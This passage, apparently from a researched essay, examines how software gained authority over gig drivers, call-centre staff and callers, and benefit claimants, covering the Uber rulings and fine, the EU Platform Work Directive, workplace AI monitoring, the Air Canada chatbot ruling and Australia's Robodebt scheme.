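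Uber also argued that its fraud checks were trade secrets and that explaining them would help people get round them. The second concern is reasonable, since a driver who knows which detours trigger a flag can take slightly shorter ones. But the court held that refusing to explain anything was disproportionate, given the harm that unexplained dismissals do to drivers. Uber had warned in one email that it might report possible criminal offences to the police, and the judges noted that a fraud accusation could also affect a driver's taxi licence.

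Two linked cases involved six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers who had asked for their data. The court ordered both companies to explain how they used driver profiles to allocate work, and ordered Uber to explain how it used them in pricing. According to WageIndicator's summary of the Ola case, the company's explanation had to be complete enough for a driver to understand or challenge a decision.

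In October 2023, the court found that Uber had still not provided the required explanation and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). At that rate, another year of delay would cost about €1.5 million, a small sum for a company of Uber's size.

### The €825 million fine

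The 2026 fine was far larger, at €824,990,000. It followed a complaint by 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took to the French regulator in 2020. The Dutch regulator handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands, and examined incidents between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations.

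Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected misconduct, such as taking a needless detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said of the drivers that "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income".

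Uber called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. About 120,000 people drove for Uber in Europe around that time, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, a statement by the Dutch regulator about an earlier penalty. On these figures, roughly one driver in 950 lost an account over ratings that year. But the 126 do not include drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, so the number understates how many people the automated decisions affected.

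The fine also shows that an operator with a low contest rate can still face a large penalty. It comes to about €4.8 million for each of the 171 drivers who complained. In the cost model, an operator that expected such a penalty would pay for extensive review, even if hardly anyone objected. But an operator saves money on reviewers immediately, while this penalty came six years after the complaint and may still be reduced or overturned on appeal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber has since stopped the violations.

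### How often the software gets it wrong

The best recent figures on mistaken deactivations come from a survey of platform workers in Texas by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stronger protection of gig workers. Simet and Bacciarelli, who write for the organisation, report that nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. By these figures, about 15 in every 100 respondents were deactivated and later cleared.

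The article does not give the number of respondents, and people who have lost an account may be more willing to answer a survey about platform work. Workers also can't always tell whether a program or a person blocked them. Some workers may never have appealed, so the share cleared is not a success rate for appeals.

Even so, the result fits poorly with a simple version of the claim that software gets authority where people rarely object. If workers reversed many of these decisions by complaining, the contest rate was not especially low, though the cost of each complaint to the platform may have been. Suppose a review costs $4, the figure used earlier, half of all deactivations are wrong, and workers challenge every wrong one. Reviewing deactivations in advance then pays for itself only if a complaint costs the platform more than $8. Reactivating an account takes little work, and a platform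 that treats drivers as contractors may not expect to owe back pay or compensation for unfair dismissal. Contractor status could therefore matter more because it lowers the cost of handling objections than because it discourages workers from objecting.

Waiting for a reversal can be very expensive for the worker. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux whose hourly pay after costs was under €4, about a third of the legal minimum. Most had gone at least one whole day in the previous year without eating properly because they lacked money. Workers in this position have no savings to live on while a platform considers an appeal.

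The threat of deactivation also affects people who keep their accounts. Drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted rides they thought unsafe, because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Some gig workers keep their own records to check whether the platform has paid them correctly, which could help in a dispute. But Sum and colleagues note that workers who do this may break the platform's rules and lose their accounts.

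### The case for automatic suspension

Platforms have good reasons to automate some suspensions. If a passenger reports at two in the morning that a driver has assaulted her, an immediate block protects the next passenger. An automatic block can also stop a driver who pads fares with detours before more people overpay. A program applies the same threshold to everyone, whereas warehouse managers can differ in how much idle time they excuse.

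The argument from speed supports temporary blocks much better than permanent closures, because once the driver is off the road, somebody has time to call him, look at the route and decide. That review also needs to be quick, since a mistaken block of an hour costs a driver a fare or two, but one of two weeks may leave him unable to pay his rent. Uber said its suspensions were usually brief. If that is right, many of the errors would be minor.

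Consistency doesn't guarantee fairness either. Suppose a platform closes any account whose average rating falls below 4.6 out of 5. All its drivers are equally good, and each passenger has a 5% chance of giving one star and otherwise gives five. Every driver's long-run average is then 4.8. But after 20 trips, three one-star ratings lower a driver's average to 4.4, and about one driver in 13 will have at least three by chance. After 500 trips, almost nobody would be below 4.6. A reviewer could notice that a new driver has too few ratings to judge, or that all three bad ones came from the same traffic jam. A rule that waited for more trips could also prevent some of these errors without human review.

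### Firms built without managers

Drivers' weak position is only one possible reason why software got so much authority over them. Platforms started out as software companies and had no depot managers to replace. They had to match huge numbers of drivers and passengers, and their apps recorded every trip. A company like this might let software assign work and close accounts even if its workers had a strong union.

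This second explanation is convincing for matching, because no human dispatcher could pair thousands of people across a city every few seconds. It is less convincing for permanent closures. Uber's figure of 126 closures for low ratings comes to about one every three days across Europe. An employee who spent an hour on each would need little more than three working weeks a year. If the regulator is right that the computer closed some of these accounts alone, neither volume nor labour costs can easily explain it. Uber may have extended a system built for more frequent decisions, such as temporary suspensions, because nothing forced it to treat closures differently.

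UPS also has detailed tracking data on its drivers, but its union contract mostly stops it from dismissing them on that evidence alone. Good data is therefore not enough to lead a company to automate dismissals. The comparison with ride-hailing and delivery platforms is imperfect because UPS already had supervisors who could make these decisions.

Amazon Flex, in which contractors deliver Amazon's parcels in their own cars, would allow a closer test. Amazon also runs warehouses, where it has managers and says that a supervisor must approve each dismissal. If software closed Flex drivers' accounts with less human review than warehouse workers get, for similar offences and with equally good records, the gap could not be due to differences between companies. It could still be due to the presence of managers in the warehouses, so the test would also need to check whether Amazon adds reviewers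 when Flex drivers gain rights.

Passengers would make another good comparison group. Uber's privacy notice listed deactivating "users" for fraud among its automated decisions, and "users" could include passengers. Passengers' records are as digital as drivers', and passengers have no managers either. But a deactivated passenger can usually switch to another app with little loss, while a driver may lose their livelihood. If Uber's staff checked passengers' cases more carefully than drivers', that would support the idea that the company protects the people who can leave.

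Where workers have gained rights, legal pressure seems so far to have reduced the software's authority to close accounts. Uber ended the automated practices that the Dutch regulator had objected to, but its software still matches drivers with passengers and sets fares. This fits the explanation that companies need software to assign work at high volume, and that weak rights let them use it for dismissals too.

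Spain has changed workers' status more than most countries. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for Glovo, a food delivery app, were employees, and the authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines. Little evidence is available about the software, including whether it now closes fewer riders' accounts.

In 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by reducing their access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. This could discourage collective protest, since each rider who joined a strike risked getting less access to shifts. An operator can thus use software to weaken workers' ability to object, which makes it safer for the operator to give the software more authority.

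### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to better protect people who work through apps. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or fire a worker, so software may go no higher than level 2 for these decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR is harder to apply because it has exceptions.

The rule covers suspension as well as dismissal, so it applies to Uber's automatic fraud blocks, and a platform that wants to suspend a driver at night will need somebody on duty. Software may still assign trips and set pay, but workers have the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists these rights, citing a statement by the European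 Commission.

Platforms could still satisfy the rule with a clerk who approves every decision without reviewing it. The Amsterdam judgment gives courts some idea of what to check, including whether the reviewer was qualified and whether anyone spoke to the driver. Other parts of the directive may help more. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they change their systems and must provide a private channel in which workers can communicate and organise. The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. In the cost model, the private channel should raise the contest rate, and employee status should raise the cost of each contested error.

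Haász (2026) notes in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that the directive bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Future software therefore could not use this data to make decisions like suspending drivers because they sound angry.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Unions fear that some governments will use the change to weaken existing labour laws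 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

Governments that are late in adopting an EU directive can be fined, but the fine doesn't help drivers whose accounts are closed during the delay. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistleblowers.

Germany also shows how employee status can fall short. Many food couriers there work for subcontractors, so a courier's legal employer may be willing to hear her complaint but have no control over the app that shut her out. The upper house of parliament has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour in the sector.

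## Call centres: from call routing to AI agents

Call-centre software routes calls to staff, and times and scores their work. It also deals with callers, who may get a refund, a refusal or a disconnected call. Staff can object through a union if they have one, while callers mostly have to complain individually or switch to another company. Companies have automated this work in stages over more than a century.

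| Stage | What the machine decides alone | Effect on staff | Effect on callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial switching | Which circuit connects two telephones | Most local operators lose their work | They place their own calls |
| Automatic call distribution | Who takes the next call, and when | They lose the pauses between calls | They wait in a queue for one type of problem |
| Electronic scripts | Which line or offer appears next | They have less say over the conversation | They hear more sales offers |
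| Automated scoring | What grade a call gets | They face coaching or discipline | Little direct effect |
| AI agents | What to answer and, if the operator allows it, whether to pay | They get the harder calls | They get the outcome, right or wrong |

### Switches and queues

In the early 1900s, an American making a local call first spoke to an operator, who connected the call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dials and mechanical switches later replaced the operator. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the telephone exchange, where selectors moved one after another to complete a circuit. The selectors determined only the call's path to the person the caller had chosen.

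Automatic telephone switching dates from 1889, but AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, give two main reasons for the delay. AT&T had built its prices, billing and equipment around operators, so it had to change much of the business along with the switchboard. The machines also paid off mainly in large markets, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers has almost 50 million possible connections.

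Dial service therefore tended to reach big cities first and small exchanges last. This fits the volume explanation better than the claim that companies automate first where people can least object. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), Feigenbaum and Gross found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80% after a city switched. Later generations of young women found other jobs, but women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to have moved to lower-paid occupations.

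Automatic call distribution, the next stage, kept the staff but gave a machine authority over them. Goldman (2021), in *Resistance in the Digital Workplace*, describes how it changed the job of Victoria Kintzer, a service representative at Bell of Pennsylvania. In the 1970s, Kintzer answered the telephone on her desk, looked up the customer in a file cabinet and dealt with the whole problem herself. If a colleague had the file, she walked over to get it and stopped to chat. By 1994, the system sent calls to her headset with no time between them. It gave her only sales calls and sent billing questions to lower-paid staff.

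The software assigned each call without a supervisor's approval, so it had decision authority over the pace of her work. If calls last five minutes, losing a 20-second pause after each one removes about 26 minutes of rest from a seven-hour shift. A person could not easily direct thousands of calls an hour, and for a similar reason Uber's software has the same kind of authority when it matches drivers with passengers.

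In the older job, Kintzer's supervisor already listened to some of her calls, and she had to raise her hand to go to the bathroom. Software made this control continuous. By 1994 it recorded the length of each call, the time between calls, her sales and her keystrokes. Supervisors still imposed discipline, so the decision to discipline a worker stays at level 2, where software only recommends.

### When a suggestion becomes an order

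AI prompts are advice only if staff can ignore them. In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI tool that suggested replies to customer-support staff during text chats. Staff, who could ignore the suggestions, solved more problems per hour with the tool, and the least experienced gained most. Other tools save staff from routine work. AP News' *AI shakes up the call center industry* (2025) describes an agent in Athens who no longer writes notes by hand and often knows a customer's problem before greeting them.

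An employer can turn this advice into something close to an order without changing the software. According to Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, some employers used AI feedback on calls only for coaching, while others fed it directly into performance evaluations. Workers in both settings could see that the AI was sometimes wrong. Those being coached took the suggestions that made sense. When the feedback counted towards an evaluation, context was often lost, and a worker might be marked down for ignoring bad advice.

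Ameenah Salaam, an officer of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), described worker-monitoring tools to senators in 2023 in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. The tools measure workers' tone, speaking pace and adherence to a script, coach them during calls and send alerts to their managers. Salaam reported that the scripts often suggested wrong solutions, some of which broke company policy. Workers could then face discipline for following them. CWA members also complained that the tools misjudged some accents and that their empathy scores were biased against workers of colour.

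The US Chamber of Commerce argues that the same tools let employers offer more targeted coaching and training, as Portside reports. Using software to score every call could also be fairer than relying on a supervisor who may happen to hear only a worker's worst one.

But a worker's score can also change because the mix of calls changes. Suppose that 60 of every 100 calls are simple and take four minutes, while the other 40 take twelve. The average is 7.2 minutes. If a chatbot then takes half of the simple calls, the same worker's average rises to about 8.6 minutes. If the target is eight minutes, she now misses it, although she works as fast as before. Some CWA contracts restrict discipline for missing targets on call length or schedules.

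Complete records also weaken protection that depends on a human decision. Interviewed in *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University, described how they affect contracts that require a good reason for dismissal. When a manager brought up one bad call, the union used to be able to reply that the worker had good figures for the year. Now a manager who wants to dismiss someone can search AI transcripts for every mistake that person has made.

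A worker who takes 1,200 calls a month and makes a mistake in 2% of them makes 24 mistakes. A supervisor who listens to five of those calls has about a 10% chance of hearing one. A program that reads every transcript could find all 24, and it could find the best worker's mistakes too. O'Brady said that arbitrators often don't see such evidence as targeted, even when the manager went looking for it because the worker had complained about conditions or taken a lot of leave. A person still decides whether to dismiss the worker, so the software stays at level 2, but it makes the worker easier to dismiss. One union has negotiated a ban on keyword searches of calls, which addresses this problem more directly than requiring a person to approve dismissals would.

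### What nearly 3,000 union members reported

Researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities surveyed nearly 3,000 call-centre workers in the CWA in 2023. Most respondents said their workplaces used many kinds of AI tools, both for tasks and for management functions such as scheduling, training and evaluation. Most also said that automated feedback worsened their stress. Salaam wrote that similar shares did not think it made their work fairer, easier or more interesting, or improved customer service.

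Greater use of AI was associated with faster work, more monitoring and discipline, and lower job satisfaction. This does not prove that the tools caused the problems, because a company that already pushes its staff hard may also buy more monitoring software. The respondents all belonged to a union that campaigns on the subject, and most American call-centre workers do not belong to a union.

The differences between tools are more informative. Tools that helped staff find product and customer information, or helped them train, were associated with higher job satisfaction. The Communications Workers of America also report mixed results in their own summary. If members had disliked AI in general, or blamed it for everything wrong with their jobs, they would probably have rated these tools badly too. The results fit the distinction between advice and authority, since a search tool leaves the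 worker to decide what to do with the answer.

The survey was also done before companies had AI agents as capable as today's. In May 2026, the CWA was asking members to complete a new survey, according to its local branch RA Union CWA 1104 (2026).

### Two ways to limit monitoring

Workers in Germany and Norway have kept software from scoring them individually. Doellgast, Wagner and O’Brady (2023), in *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, compared contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in each country. Worker representatives at both companies protected staff from some forms of remote monitoring, but relied on different rights.

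In Germany, the works council had a say before the software was introduced because it had co-determination rights over monitoring technology. *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (Greco, 2023) reports that the company agreed to consult the council before buying new technology and to set out the digital changes it planned for the next two years.

In Norway, the conflict came after management had introduced AI software that increased surveillance and had used video monitoring to record workers' screens. When the union and management could not agree, the union complained to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, which ruled that the monitoring was illegal. Management then returned to negotiations. The two sides set up a taskforce on an AI speech analysis tool, and the taskforce limited how the tool could be used to identify individual workers' performance.

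Norwegian unions had used this route before. At DNB Liv, a life insurer, a computer system timed customer-service staff, who were allowed eight minutes a day for the toilet, smoking, private calls and reading the newspaper. Staff representatives went to their union, and the privacy regulator began looking into it, according to The Local's *Workers get eight minutes for toilet breaks* (2012).

The German approach lets workers prevent harm, while the Norwegian one corrects it after staff have worked under the system. But Virginia Doellgast, who led the comparison, pointed out to Greco that Norway's data protection law covers every worker. Many Germans have no collective agreement or only a weak works council. Both companies in the comparison had unionised workforces, so it is better evidence of how unions used these rights than of how much the rights help workers without a union.

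Deutsche Telekom provides the most detailed example of such limits. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, describe its agreements with its works council:

- The company may gather performance data only for groups of at least five employees.
- Employees can see their own figures and decide whether to share them, and team leaders may not ask for them.
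- The company may not use speech analytics to monitor employees' emotions.
- People, rather than AI, must make significant decisions about staff.

The first rule does not depend on how carefully anyone reviews the software's output. When the data covers only groups of five, the software cannot produce a warning that names a worker. Amazon's practice of picking out the slowest 5% of workers would be impossible with such data. The rule also makes it harder for team leaders to find the one person who needs help, although the agreements still let them listen to some calls.

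Amazon itself has accepted a limit of this kind in Germany. After a dispute that went to an arbitration board, its Alexa business agreed with the works council in 2020 not to use performance data from algorithms to promote or dismiss people. Alexa staff have different skills from warehouse workers and may be harder to replace, so German law alone does not explain the difference between this agreement and the dismissals in Baltimore. The agreement does show that the company can manage without using the data this way.

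A 2022 Italian agreement makes the same distinction between assigning work and evaluating workers that the courts made for Uber. It lets the telecommunications companies Wind and TIM use Afiniti, an AI tool that decides which call-centre worker takes each call, but not to watch workers or monitor their individual performance. Data from those decisions stays out of evaluations.

In a 2024 survey of American workers, union members were 33% more likely than others to report regular automated monitoring, and 82% more likely to report that software regularly assigned their schedules and tasks, according to Equitable Growth (2026). This may be because unionised employers are larger, or because union members know more about the systems when their contracts require notice. Whatever the reason, the figures are evidence against the idea that employers monitor only workers who cannot object. Extensive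 monitoring can coexist with a contract that limits discipline based on it, as it does at UPS.

### Job cuts that companies took back

Chatbots answer some calls that staff used to take, and managers then have to decide whether to keep the staff. Their decision affects how much authority the software has. If a company dismisses the people who could correct a chatbot, a caller who gets a wrong answer has nobody to appeal to.

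In December 2023, KB Bank in South Korea planned to end its contracts with two call-centre companies in Daejeon, and 240 people would have lost their jobs. The bank had about 1,000 call-centre agents, all employed by contractors. Their union attributed the decision to a 30% fall in customer contacts after the bank introduced AI chatbots. The union put up a protest tent in front of the bank and won support from the public, politicians and the union of the bank's own employees, which issued a statement of solidarity. The bank kept both contracts.

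These agents had a weak legal position because the bank was not their employer, but they still forced it to reverse the decision. Power to object can therefore come from publicity as well as legal rights. The account in the 2025 paper by Doellgast and colleagues rests on an interview with the union's president, so the bank might explain the reversal differently.

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot in 2023, four days after officials had certified the staff's vote to form a union. Salaam, whose union represented the staff, called the replacement union busting. People who turn to such a helpline may be badly placed to recognise poor advice, let alone complain about it, but the charity soon had to shut the chatbot down because a few users posted screenshots of its inappropriate responses on social media. The Wall Street Journal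 reported that the chatbot had given dieting tips.

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Without pressure from a union, Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, though it kept the assistant.

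Klarna's customers can pay in other ways if they dislike the service. In the cost model, this raises r, the loss the operator bears even if no one complains, because Klarna loses business when customers leave quietly.

Most companies seem to be changing their human agents' jobs as they adopt AI. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 321 customer-service leaders and found that 85% were expanding their agents' responsibilities, while 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. Because these shares add up to 116%, at least 16% of the leaders must have been in both groups.

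Many workers describe this shift less favourably than Gartner, which calls it a move towards "higher-value tasks". When AI handles the simple problems, the remaining calls are complicated, and many of the callers have already argued with a chatbot. A survey of call-centre workers by the Federation of Korean Trade Unions found that average daily complaints per worker rose from 8.55 to 10.08 after their employers introduced AI. About 61% said conditions had worsened, according to Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*. The federation has an interest in the result, and workers may not remember earlier complaint numbers exactly. Still, O'Brady described the same pattern in North America, where he also saw more staff taking stress leave.

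Complaints about software therefore often reach workers who did not choose it and can't change it. The operator pays for the time staff spend on angry calls, but the workers bear the abuse, so objections cost the operator less than they appear to from the caller's side. This weakens the pressure to correct the software.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal considered who should pay when a chatbot gives a customer wrong information. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after the trip, and staff refused to pay him.

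Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, described this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It ruled that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

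The chatbot had no decision authority over the refund, since it only gave advice and human staff refused the claim. Its advice caused harm because Moffatt relied on it when he bought the ticket. Customers usually can't tell how much authority a company has given its software, and the ruling protects them from having to guess. It also discourages companies from letting a chatbot make generous promises that staff then refuse to keep.

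The ruling does less to make errors expensive. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 100 travellers that they can each get C$650 back, and two of them go to the tribunal and win C$812 each. The airline pays C$1,624, while the other 98 together go without the C$63,700 they had reason to expect. Few people will go through a legal process, even one designed to work without lawyers, for a sum this small. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts, so a later customer may have to argue the whole case again.

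### Refunds, refusals and the way to a human

To refund a late parcel, an AI agent must find the order, check the delivery record, apply the company's policy and send the money. AT&T's history suggests why companies may be slow to deploy such agents. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that a task is harder to automate when it is connected to many others, and they expect the same problem with many uses of AI. An agent that pays refunds has to work with billing, stock records and fraud checks, while a chatbot that explains the refund policy can work beside a company's old systems.

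The operator decides which of these tools the agent can use and sets limits on them. For example, it can let the agent refund up to $50 but require it to pass larger claims to a person, or let it cancel a subscription but not close an account. Companies seldom publish such limits, and layoff figures are weak evidence of them, since a company that cuts half its staff may still require a person to approve every refund.

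A cap on refunds limits how much the operator can overpay, but it does not protect callers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 claims of $40 each, wrongly paying 300 and wrongly refusing another 300. The wrong payments cost the operator $12,000. If 10% of the wrongly refused callers complain, and each complaint takes $30 of staff time before the claim is paid, the operator spends $900 on complaints and keeps the $10,800 it owes the other 270 callers.

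An operator that considered only these costs would have a person check payments and let the software refuse claims on its own. This prediction is easy to test because a company's records show who approved each payment and refusal.

Wrong refusals lose the operator more money when callers can leave. If one in five of the 300 wrongly refused customers goes to a competitor, and each was worth $200, the operator loses another $12,000 and would have done better to check the refusals. A company therefore has a reason to have a person review refusals only if its customers can go elsewhere, as an online shop's can. The claim about power to object applies to callers too, and Klarna's change of course fits it.

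Blocking an account can do much more damage than refusing a refund, especially when the account holds someone's wages. A quick block may stop a theft, but, as with Uber's drivers, the need for speed does not justify keeping the account closed for weeks. Article 22 of the GDPR requires a significant effect, so a person who loses access to her bank account would have a much stronger case than one who loses $40. Many small refusals may therefore fall outside Article 22, the main European rule that gives people a way to reach a human, even if together they cost callers a great deal.

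Collective agreements protect some bank employees more broadly than this. According to the 2025 study by Doellgast and colleagues, a 2021 Spanish agreement gives them the right not to be subject to decisions based exclusively on automated variables and to ask for a person to intervene. The bank's customers were not a party to it. In the United States, Salaam asked Congress to give workers and the public the right to appeal to a human against decisions by AI systems, which would give callers and staff the same right.

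A right to appeal to a person does little for callers who can't reach one. O'Brady told Isaacs that companies are making it harder for customers to reach staff directly, and that staff have to keep telling callers to use the automated systems. An AI agent classed as level 4 because callers can appeal to a person may therefore operate at level 5 in practice. Even callers who reach a person get no human review if that person can see the refusal on her screen but her software won't let her issue a refund.

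Some call centres have staff with few protections and callers who cannot get help elsewhere. Maximus, a contractor for the US government, runs call centres for Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, and for insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Its non-union workers went on strike in 2022 and 2023 over automated software that governed the flow of calls, too little time between calls and inadequate bathroom breaks. Salaam cites a report that AI allowed managers at Maximus to follow several calls at once and spot changes in mood. The software mostly set the pace of work and directed managers' attention, which is less authority over staff than the claim might suggest. An unhelpful answer could cause callers trouble with their health insurance, and they had no competing Medicare helpline to call.

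## Welfare benefits: automated debts and fraud findings

In the 2010s, government agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly accused large numbers of benefit claimants. Inquiries, audits and lawsuits have since exposed much of how they did it. Software had far more authority in Australia and Michigan than in the Netherlands, where officials made many of the worst decisions themselves.

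### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The royal commission that investigated it described its automation as an "extremely rigid" system of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The scheme did not use machine learning.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, had claimants' own reports of their earnings in each fortnight. The tax office had employers' reports of what they had paid each person over the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme combined them:

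1. The software took a person's employment income for the year from the tax records.
2. It spread this income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. The department invited the person to explain any gap.
5. If she couldn't, the department demanded repayment of the benefits it attributed to the gap.

The averaging fails for anyone whose income changes during the year. Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so her tax record shows A$26,000. In a simplified version of the income test, a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

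| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Wages after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | No claim | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual wages | No claim | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | No claim | A$50 |

The software would calculate that the department had overpaid Mia by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. She would get a bill for A$5,850, although she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing.

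Richard Glenn, who investigated complaints about government agencies as Australia's acting ombudsman, describes a similar case in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). A woman he calls Ms H left a job in November 2010 and then claimed benefits, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. She received a debt notice for A$5,874.53. When she asked for a reassessment, an officer wrongly decided she had worked there all year, and a debt collector then demanded immediate payment. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

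In the automated version, the software averaged wages over the employment period the employer had reported to the tax office. An accurate end date would therefore have protected Ms H, but it could not have protected a casual worker whose shifts varied. Averaging could also make a debt too small, but the department told Glenn that it had not modelled how often averaging overestimated or underestimated what people owed.

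An expert who reported to the royal commission explains on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Since 1980, Australia has amended its social security law more than 20 times to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work. The formula worked worst for claimants who took the work the law encouraged.

### Why few people could disprove a debt

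Under the older manual process, an officer who suspected an overpayment asked the claimant for payslips. If that failed, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Department guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income.

The new scheme moved this work to the claimant. The department stopped asking employers for records, although it still had the power to do so, and treated the averaged figure as correct unless the person supplied a better one. It made this change before it automated the process. From July 2015, staff worked through 100,000 discrepancies by hand, but they had to apply the same faulty rule, averaging the tax data whenever a claimant's answer was missing or incomplete.

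The fully automated process began in September 2016. The software sent a letter giving the person 21 days to go online, then a reminder. If they did not respond, it calculated the debt and issued a debt notice, and it could add a 10% recovery fee. Debts could also go to a collection agency automatically. This is level 4 on the scale of decision authority, because the debt took effect and the person then had to seek a review.

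Many people had trouble responding:

- Some letters went to addresses where people had not lived for years.
- Until January 2017, the letters did not include the telephone number of the team that could help.
- The debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, while the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years.
- Some former employers had closed, changed owners or lost their payroll records.
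- The letter asked people to "confirm" their income. A security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S did so because the annual total was right, and received a debt of A$3,777.43 that the department later reduced to zero.

A pilot in 2015 had given the department some warning of this. Only 40% of the people it wrote to made contact, and half of those used the tax office's figures, so at most one person in five gave different ones. About 2% appealed. By the time the department wrote up the pilot, staff had reviewed eight of these appeals and changed or cancelled the debt in seven. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a low appeal rate was poor evidence of accuracy.

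Glenn was more favourable to the system than later investigators. He concluded that it could calculate debts accurately if people entered complete information. He also objected to a widely reported "error rate" of 20%, which was the share of people who owed nothing once they had explained a discrepancy. The older manual process had produced a similar share. His defence depends on people being able to find and enter the information, but many of his own case studies describe people who could not.

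Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, yet the scheme continued. The department could cancel one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended publishing significant first-tier decisions, which would let other claimants use them.

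### Hidden legal advice and a A$2.4 billion bill

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the proposal, which mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

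By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017 and resumed it after Glenn concluded that April that it complied with the law. The commission found that another senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the ombudsman's office during that investigation. It did not refer either official for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence.

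In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the findings. The government later cancelled all debts based even partly on averaging.

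*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Some may have been overpaid, but averaging could not show who or by how much.

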